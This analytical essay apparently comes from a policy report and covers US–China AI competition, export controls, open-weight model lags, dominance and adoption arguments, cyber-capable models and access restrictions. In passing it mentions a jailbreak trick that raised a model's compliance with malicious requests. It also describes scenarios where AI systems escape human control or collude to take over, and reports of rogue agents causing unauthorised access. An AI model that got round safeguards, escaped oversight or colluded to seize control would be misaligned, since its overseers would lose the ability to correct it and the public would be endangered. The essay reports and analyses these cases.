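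The second curve holds only if better AI keeps raising the rate of progress. If AI doubles the speed of the leader's research only once, and the follower gets the same doubling half a year later, the ratio rises from 1.65 to 2.7 during that half year and then stops growing.

Several things could keep the leader's relative advantage from continuing to grow. The easiest ideas may run out, so that each improvement takes more research than the last. AI researchers may think of far more experiments than their chips can run. The advantage would also grow more slowly if the leader sold access to its best AI, because the follower's engineers could use it to write their own code.

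The data so far fit steady exponential growth better than growth as exp(t²). The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, while models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. Fogelson and colleagues note that an index of this type rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. Exponential growth therefore appears on it as a straight line, while growth as exp(t²) would bend upwards.

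The change from 6 to 14 points looks more like a single jump than the start of an upward bend. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as in the past, which could be another jump. The second curve would be convincing only if several such jumps came at shorter and shorter intervals.

### How far behind China is

By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, however, concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). The index found that the two countries' models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

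The two sources disagree on whether a Chinese model has ever led, presumably because they rely on different tests. Their figures for the size of the gap are easier to reconcile, because a lead that is small as a percentage can still take more than half a year to close. At 14 points a year, a seven-month gap is about eight points on Epoch's index, or 5% of the 159 points that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored in April 2026.

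Tests with a maximum score also show smaller gaps as models improve, even when the leader's advantage on long tasks is growing. Suppose the leader's AI makes a mistake in 1% of the steps in a task and the follower's makes one in 2%. On a test of single steps, they score 99% and 98%. A few years later, the error rates have fallen to 0.01% and 0.1%, and the difference in scores has shrunk from one percentage point to 0.09. But the length of task that each can finish without a mistake half the time has risen from 69 steps to about 6,900 for the leader, and from 34 to about 690 for the follower. The leader can now do tasks about ten times as long as the follower can, up from twice as long.

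Fogelson and colleagues prove a general result about two developers whose effective compute, which includes the benefit of better algorithms, grows exponentially at different rates. On any measure of capability with an upper limit, the gap between them eventually disappears. On a measure without one, and with reasonably regular growth, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective compute. That is extremely slow. Multiplying compute by 100, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations, raises log(log C) from 4.05 to 4.13. The length of task an AI can complete grows much faster.

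Which measure matters depends on how the AI is used. Fogelson and colleagues describe a software engineer who checks an AI's work every few hours and will soon hardly notice the difference between the best model and a cheaper one. Another engineer, who wants to hand over longer and longer tasks, will keep noticing the difference. Government departments vary in the same way. A tax office that needs forms processed correctly could manage with a follower's model, while a weapons laboratory working on open-ended problems might always want the best one available. The theorem applies most directly to a follower whose compute keeps growing more slowly than the leader's. China may or may not fit that description.

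Even a lag in months depends on how it is defined. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that models appear at intervals and rarely have equal scores, so an analyst has to compare a follower with a slightly better or slightly worse frontier model, or fit smooth curves to the scores of both groups. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Kimi was therefore more than eight months behind when compared with GPT-5, but five months behind when compared with Gemini. scaling01 prefers smooth curves, which avoid the choice between models but can hide a sudden change.

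### Why the lag of open models is a different number

Epoch AI also measures how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The average lag between January and May 2026 was four months, or eight points on the index, compared with three months in an earlier analysis that ran to October 2025. The method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of repeated calculations with resampled test results. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. Epoch says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

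The open-weight lag is an imperfect measure of China's lag. The best open-weight models come from China, but not all Chinese models are open-weight, and not all open-weight models are Chinese. Alibaba offers its Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service, and OpenAI has published the parameters of gpt-oss-120b. If an American company published its best model tomorrow, the open-weight lag would fall to zero without Chinese developers catching up at all. The lag would grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, even if China's capabilities stayed the same.

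The average lags of seven months for China and four for open models cover different periods and use different methods, which probably explains most of the three-month difference between them. The difference can't mean that China is three months behind the open-weight frontier, because Chinese companies made the best open-weight models of early 2026.

The open-weight lag is a better guide for a country that has chips but no leading developer, because it indicates roughly how long the country must wait for models it can run itself. The wait also depends on the task. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills, where GLM-5.3 was the best open model. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test based on assembling IKEA furniture.

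A model half a year behind is already good enough for some purposes. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. A government with an excellent closed model still has to defend its browsers against anyone who can download GLM-5.3.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives two scenarios for how long the American lead lasts. In both, AI systems work like a "country of geniuses in a data center". The scenarios differ mainly in what the US government does in 2026.

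In one scenario, the United States tightens its controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. By 2028 every leading developer is American, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When one of these developers makes a major advance, China doesn't have a similar one until 2029 or 2030.

In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China puts its models to use faster than the United States does, and sells cheap systems to much of the world from data centres run by Huawei and Alibaba.

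Anthropic argues that algorithmic improvements can't replace chips, because finding them takes experiments that need chips. It expects this effect to grow stronger as AI does more of the research, so that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". It thinks Chinese developers have stayed close only because they are talented, get American chips despite export controls, and copy American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

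Epoch's figures give a rough idea of how much would have to change for Anthropic's 12-to-24-month lead to come true. Suppose China is eight points behind in mid-2026 and the American frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year. For a 12-month lag in mid-2028, China's progress would have to slow to 11 points a year, which seems possible. For a 24-month lag, it would have to slow to 4, less than a third of the frontier's pace. If American progress instead doubled to 28 points a year, China could continue at 14 and would be about 15 months behind in mid-2028. The upper end of Anthropic's range therefore requires a severe slowdown in China, compounding progress in the United States, or some of each.

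Anthropic's evidence about compute is suggestive but indirect. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This compares companies rather than countries, and it leaves out the American chips that Chinese developers smuggle in or rent abroad and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. In another study Anthropic cites, the United States has about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if Washington strengthens its restrictions. Neither comparison measures how much compute Chinese developers can use today.

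The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, found that a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This difference isn't evidence of a technical gap, because a very capable model could comply just as often.

Anthropic's scenarios cover only two of the four combinations of controls and leads, pairing tighter controls with a long lead and weaker controls with a close race. They omit a world in which Washington tightens the controls and China stays close anyway, perhaps because it learns to make good chips or finds more efficient methods. They also omit one in which the controls weaken and the United States stays well ahead. The first missing scenario matters most to an American planner because it would show what the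 country lacks if the recommended policy fails.

In the second scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, which is close to the gap Epoch already measures. Anthropic's introduction mentions China "even overtaking America", but this does not happen in the scenario itself. The situation gets worse by 2028 mostly because of how China uses its models.

ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's position to religious belief, held with too much confidence and too little interest in contrary evidence. The comparison is harsh, since Anthropic calls its estimates of the lead uncertain and concedes that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, cheap energy and plenty of data. But Anthropic also dismisses most Chinese claims that export controls are futile, on the grounds that the claims are meant to influence American policy, and it doesn't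 apply the same suspicion to itself.

Anthropic would benefit from all three of the policies it recommends. Tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation would protect its main product from cheap imitations, and government support for exporting American AI would bring it customers. The advice could still be right, and the company knows things about distillation that outsiders don't, but officials should look for evidence from people who don't sell the models.

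### What export controls and limits on copying can buy

Chinese developers get around the controls, according to cases Anthropic lists. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Current controls allow this because they cover the sale of chips but not their remote use.

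The scale of distillation is harder to judge. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models (SolaScript, 2026). These figures come from Anthropic, the target, and they don't show how much the copied answers improved any model.

Distillation, in which a laboratory trains its model on a better model's answers, also has a limit, because the laboratory has less to learn as its own model catches up. Distillation can therefore explain why Chinese models are close behind, but it would be a poor explanation if one of them moved clearly ahead.

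*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a simple way to think about blocking one route to an equivalent model while others stay open. Each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time, and if the routes are independent, their rates add up. In an invented example, a Chinese developer would need an average of two years to match an American model through its own research, two through distillation, or three through theft. The combined rate is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3 per year, so the average wait until one of them works is nine months.

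| Routes still open | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Research, distillation and theft | 9 months |
| Research and theft | About 14 months |
| Research only | 24 months |

Stopping distillation adds five months to a country's lead, and stopping theft as well adds almost ten more. The benefit may come only when a government closes the last loophole, so seeing little change after closing one doesn't mean the policy is useless. The government may also never manage to close the last one.

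In practice, the ways a country can catch up are linked. Anthropic points out that distillation takes a minimum amount of compute, so a shortage of chips would slow both research and copying. This is a good argument for giving chip controls priority over the other measures.

Commey's main concern is that restrictions may delay defenders more than attackers. A foreign intelligence service can steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, while a hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software usually can't. Under the assumed rates in Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers wait about 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders about 1.43. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements, and they don't prove that companies should publish their models, since publication also helps criminals with few resources. But a small state without a spy agency or an AI industry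 is in the same position as the defenders, so a restriction aimed at China could easily delay that state longer than it delays China.

Analysts also disagree about how long a delay lasts. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* supports the idea that leads compound but is skeptical of cutting off a superpower's supplies, because the superpower would build its own supply chain within years. Anthropic replies, in effect, that China invested heavily in chips for years before the controls began and still can't make enough good ones. It lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and can't produce enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Sullivan and Feldman argue that the value of the controls depends on why copying is easy. The controls are nearly worthless if China has its own supply of good chips, but they still delay it somewhat if it relies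 on theft or distillation.

The value of delaying China with export controls depends on when AI begins to automate research, a date scenario planners usually try to leave open. A three-year delay could be decisive if this begins in 2028 and leads compound from then on. If it begins in 2040, China will have had more than a decade to build its chip industry, and the controls will have given it a reason to hurry. Defending export controls on the grounds that leads compound therefore requires a forecast of when AI will begin to automate research.

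### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about things that people could measure, although not all of them can do so from outside the companies.

| Measurement | Result that would favour compounding | Result that would favour catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the frontier on a scale with no maximum | It rises year after year | It stays steady, or jumps once |
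| How much AI speeds up research at leading and trailing developers | Far more at the leaders | About the same at both |
| Compute needed to match the best model of a year ago | It stays out of followers' reach | It falls to what followers can afford |
| China's lag after a loophole closes | It keeps growing | It grows for a while, then shrinks |

Data for the second row would be the most informative, but nobody has it. METR needed access from inside Anthropic to make its estimate for the company, and a comparison would require similar access to a Chinese developer. An easier check is to find out which AI tools Chinese engineers use. If they write most of their code with American models, the leader is sharing its speed-up, and its lead should grow less than the theory predicts.

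The last row is close to a natural experiment if somebody records the lag before the rules change and uses tests that neither side has seen. Even then, the lag might not move for a year or more, because Chinese developers could stockpile chips before a new control takes effect. American companies might also hold back their best models, as some already do, which would make the lag between released models shorter than the real one. An evaluator with access to the unreleased models could correct for this, but only on the American side unless Chinese companies gave the same access.

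## Whether a technical lead becomes national power

A country can have the best AI and still gain little power from it. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but China gains ground because it puts its models to use faster. Planners disagree about how far better use can make up for a worse model. Some think a country with a large enough lead would overwhelm every rival, however well the rivals used their own AI. Others think power comes mainly from adoption, or depends on who controls the technology during its development.

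### A lead large enough to overcome nuclear weapons

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the "dominance doctrine", the view that the first to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everybody else. Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument has several steps, and any of them could fail.

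| Step | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research, and the leader pulls further ahead | Too few chips, or followers who copy the results |
| The leader keeps control of its AI | The AI pursues goals of its own |
| The AI designs new weapons and defences | The laws of physics rule out the weapons that would matter |
| The leader builds, tests and deploys them | Factories, materials and trials take too long |
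| The leader can disarm its rivals at little cost | A few nuclear weapons survive |
| The leader stops all other AI programmes by force or threats | Rivals attack before it is ready |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies in most conflicts, for instance with next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, but a nuclear-armed enemy could still retaliate. With a "strategic monopoly", the leader could also prevent retaliation, perhaps by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building defences that stop the enemy's remaining missiles.

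A strategic monopoly requires extraordinary reliability. Suppose a rival has 400 nuclear warheads. If the leader destroys 90% of them before launch and its defences stop 90% of the rest, four get through. If both figures are 99%, the chance that at least one warhead gets through falls to about 4%, provided that each warhead's fate is independent of the others. But warheads carried on the same submarine survive or are destroyed together. If the leader misses a single submarine carrying 40 of them, defences that stop 99% of warheads still have a 33% chance of letting at least one through.

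Building and testing the weapons is the most doubtful part of the argument. A government can test interceptors on its own missiles, but it can't rehearse the whole attack against a real enemy, so it would have to risk its cities on the accuracy of a simulation. Production is also slow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, suggests that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, but the state would have to build those factories first, and rivals would probably notice them. Cyberweapons need no factories, which makes them the best candidate for a sudden advantage, but one that had to disable every nuclear weapon at once would be just as hard to rehearse.

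Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is less helpful than it looks because the Aztecs had no weapon that could destroy Spanish cities. The Spaniards also relied on smallpox and many thousands of local allies.

*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't recommend a race for dominance, because it expects rivals to sabotage any project that seems likely to succeed, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep this deterrence stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

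Sabotage only works as a deterrent if the rival knows when to act. If an AI can make decisive discoveries inside a data centre with few outward signs, as Pruet and colleagues think possible, the rival may find out too late. It may also panic and attack a project that was far from success. A state that wants to rely on this kind of deterrence therefore needs spies who understand AI research and a way to damage a protected data centre. Few states have both, and the rest would have to accept whatever balance the superpowers reached.

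The dominance doctrine also assumes that the winner keeps control of both its AI and its own society. Supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine agree that AI will progress very quickly but expect it to escape human control, in which case a technical lead would benefit nobody. Even a state that won the race might become unstable at home.

### Why adoption may matter more

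In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) considers what the United States or China could do with AGI, assuming it exists or is about to. It concludes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to find specific valuable tasks that AGI could do at lower cost than the alternatives, and this might not always work. CNAS describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. A country could lose power through some of these, for instance if its AI escaped control or mass unemployment divided its people.

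Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the armed forces depends mainly on how they assimilate it. He compared an army that cannot assimilate AI to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Another interviewee thought officials had enough information about AI but didn't yet believe it in their gut, which is why some experts want commanders to try the systems themselves.

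Suppose an army takes ten hours to strike a target: four to analyse the images, three to get approval and three to carry out the attack. The best AI cuts the analysis to a few minutes, so the strike takes about six hours. A rival has a worse model but uses it at every stage and halves the time each one takes, so its strike takes five hours. The first army can't catch up by buying an even better model for its analysts, because the analysis already takes almost no time. It has to change how officers approve strikes or how units carry them out.

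Factory owners first used electricity as a direct replacement for the central engine that drove their machines, and Pruet and colleagues suggest that people may be making the same mistake with AI. They estimate that the United States has more than five million specialised AI chips. Those chips could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written, yet this capacity hasn't transformed the foundations of national power. Either the models aren't good enough, or nobody has worked out how to use so much output. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the argument to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology*, and expect the transformation to take decades.

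Early measurements of AI at work fit this view. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI assisted with between half an hour and three hours of work a week in many American jobs, and a study in which AI tools raised productivity by 14%. If those assisted hours became 14% more productive, a 40-hour week would yield between 0.2% and 1% more. This shows how small the total effect of a useful tool can be when people use it for only part of their work. The studies are from 2023 to early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models could do.

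Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the adoption argument. They expect successful adoption to be a determining factor in national strength, and they consider designing a military drone easier than securing its supply chain or reorganising an army around it. They disagree with the argument mainly over how much AI itself will change.

The weakest part of the adoption argument is its assumption that future AI will need as much help from organisations as today's AI does. An assistant saves time only when an employee remembers to use it, but an AI agent that could do the employee's whole job, including meetings and paperwork, would require much less reorganisation. If such agents could also plan the reorganisation, the country with the best ones might also adopt AI fastest, although armies would still have to decide whether to let agents approve strikes.

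### Cyber security offers evidence for both sides

Anthropic's Mythos models are very good at finding flaws in software. The company previewed the first one in April 2026 and gave access only to selected institutions, so they could repair flaws before criminals exploited them. According to *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, some of these institutions reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The consulting firm Booz Allen says one of its analysts used the model to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team several months.

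This is a striking gain from a single model, though the figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. Finding a flaw doesn't make a system safer until someone repairs it. If one engineer needed a day to repair and test each of the 129,000 flaws, the work would take nearly 590 engineers a year. Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck and advises managers to set aside more staff for it.

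An attacker needs only one flaw that works and, unlike a defender, doesn't have to get a repair approved or keep a hospital running in the meantime. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* reports a second-hand claim that Mythos 5 got into almost all of the US National Security Agency's cyber systems within hours during a controlled test. The claim should be treated with caution until the agency publishes details. Even if it is true, getting into a network in an authorised test is easier than staying hidden there and causing damage at the right moment in a war. Still, a small team could use a model like this without reorganising an army, so a technical lead probably turns into power faster in cyberattacks than in most other areas.

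Meanwhile, the US government struggled to use American models. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the defence department and national security agencies had been using Anthropic's models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The company wanted to rule out their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and one court permanently blocked a key designation, but an appeals court upheld another, which still lets the department remove the company's products.

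Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, found that by June, technology leaders at civilian agencies didn't have clear instructions on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks. The defence department was less dependent on one supplier, since by May it had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. But the dispute shows that the American state does not automatically share in an American company's lead.

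### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues, writing for RAND, developed scenarios that vary in how many actors develop AGI and who gains power as a result. They reviewed the literature, drafted the scenarios and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. They chose scenarios for their potential impact rather than their likelihood.

| Who develops AGI | Scenario | Outcome | Main reason |
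|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The US gains | The US and its allies adopt AGI quickly and deny chips to their rivals |
| Several actors | Cold War 2 | US adversaries gain | AGI is expensive, and China reaches parity with the US |
| Several actors | The Wild Frontier | Both sides lose power | AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and radicals all obtain it |
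| Several actors | The Corked Bottle | Development is restricted | An accident leads to a treaty, though both superpowers cheat |
| One leading actor | The New '90s | The US gains | The US government controls AGI, and rivals cannot get enough chips or steal models |
| One leading actor | Authoritarian Advantage | China gains | AGI suits authoritarian government, and China spreads it widely |
| One leading actor | The AGI Coup | Both sides lose power | AI systems work together and take control |
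| One leading actor | Mushroom Cloud Computing | Development stops | China fears permanent weakness and risks a war |

Pavel and colleagues call centralisation a crucial determinant of the outcome, but their own grid doesn't really support this. Each of the four outcomes appears once with several developers and once with a single leader, so the number of actors with AGI doesn't alone determine whether the United States gains or loses. Centralisation may affect how much the winner gains more than who wins. In The New '90s, the United States decides who gets access to the most advanced AGI, while in the scenario with a coalition of democracies it leads but also depends on its allies.

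Other assumptions determine the winner, including whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of its development. In the coalition scenario, defences keep pace and many organisations can safely use AGI. The unfinished repairs after Mythos look more like The New '90s, though one model's first few months are weak evidence of a lasting imbalance.

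The coalition scenario shows most clearly how a better model leads to American power. American companies, universities and ministries adopt AGI quickly and become more productive. Their success attracts more investment, which funds better AI, while restrictions on chips slow down China and Russia. Pavel and colleagues doubt a central assumption here, that leading in the technology brings any geopolitical advantage. A fast follower might get most of the benefits without paying for the research. But they add that a follower without enough compute might be unable to catch up.

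Adoption also matters in the scenarios that are supposed to be about control. In The New '90s, other countries are a little over a year behind in creating AGI but several years behind in using it. In Authoritarian Advantage, China wins mainly by spreading AI through its economy and selling surveillance systems abroad. Two years earlier, the experts consulted for RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance but could be better at integrating existing AI into its workplaces and weapons.

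Authoritarian Advantage also relies on a weaker assumption. Subordinates often tell dictators what they want to hear, and the scenario supposes that a loyal and truthful AI would solve this problem. But a government that trains its AI to repeat the official line about the economy might get the same flattering answers from the AI as from its ministers.

Most interviewees were AI experts, which may have drawn attention away from factors such as geography or alliances. The outcomes are also about the United States and its adversaries. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth outcome, in which both superpowers gain power relative to everyone else, but they folded it into the first two because one superpower usually gains more than the other. For Brazil or Poland, that fifth outcome might be the most important. A planner there would care more about whether the country could use AGI on acceptable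 terms than about which superpower was slightly ahead.

### Access as a gap between states

When American companies restricted their strongest cyber models in 2026, countries that build no leading models saw early on how they could lose access to the technology. That loss can happen in a day, whereas a shortage of chips or researchers takes years to develop and years to fix.

At first, the companies mostly decided who could use the models. In April, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defenders and briefed the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). In May, it offered European partners a newer model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Most governments still could not use Anthropic's more powerful Mythos, as Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* reported. Organisations spent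 two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and by early June it had granted it to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

On 12 June, the US commerce department reportedly imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards. The rules barred foreign nationals, including citizens of the Five Eyes countries. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). It lifted the export controls on 30 June.

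Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, access to Mythos, but the two sides spent months negotiating the type and scope of that access. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, as Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Britain's AI Security Institute had been one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but according to an unnamed source it did not get 5.1 either.

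In December, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyber security teams in the US public sector, through a section of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work. unwire.hk reports that approved customers there can use it for work covered by American arms-export rules. Within eight months, a tool for repairing software had also become available for American defence work.

In the British government's Take-Off scenario, allies also wait months for limited access, but the AI is far more powerful and the world has changed a great deal. The restrictions of June 2026 came much earlier, over a model that could find software flaws but couldn't run a country's infrastructure. Planners in allied countries should therefore include a loss of access even in their milder scenarios.

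The restrictions had a sensible purpose. If criminals had received Mythos on the same day as hospitals, the hospitals would probably have suffered more. Countries without access also benefit when an American company repairs software that everyone uses, as long as they install the update promptly. But nobody in the American programme is likely to check the software that runs another country's tax office. Published repairs can also help attackers. An open-weight Chinese model has already turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

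Australia's experience shows another side of this dependence. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) covers the aftermath of a breach involving the country's Medicare statistics. OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access and for notifying the government late, then offered technical support, credits for cyber defence and a taskforce to improve incident reporting. The offer may well be useful, but it leaves Australia relying for part of its defence on the company it is trying to hold responsible. The government plans to require AI companies to report incidents with rogue agents to the affected organisation and the country's signals intelligence agency. It can impose this rule without a leading model of its own, but it still has to get foreign companies to comply.

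A country in this position can reduce the gap by dealing with more than one supplier, as Europe did when it accepted OpenAI's model while waiting for Anthropic's. It can also ask for contracts that cover new versions and require notice before access ends, although a contract with a company offers little protection against the company's government. Finally, it can keep an open-weight model as a fallback. The best open models are about half a year behind in cyber skills, which would be a serious handicap against a state with the latest model, but they could be enough for routine checks.

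An AI that finds flaws doesn't help a ministry that has nobody to fix them. Suppose one country's model finds 1,000 serious flaws a month and its engineers can fix 100. Another country has an older model that finds 400, and its engineers can fix 300. The second country fixes three times as many. Finding more flaws wouldn't help either country yet, because both already find more than they can fix. Before a government uses its diplomatic influence to get the newest model, it should find out whether its current model or a shortage of engineers limits how many flaws it fixes.
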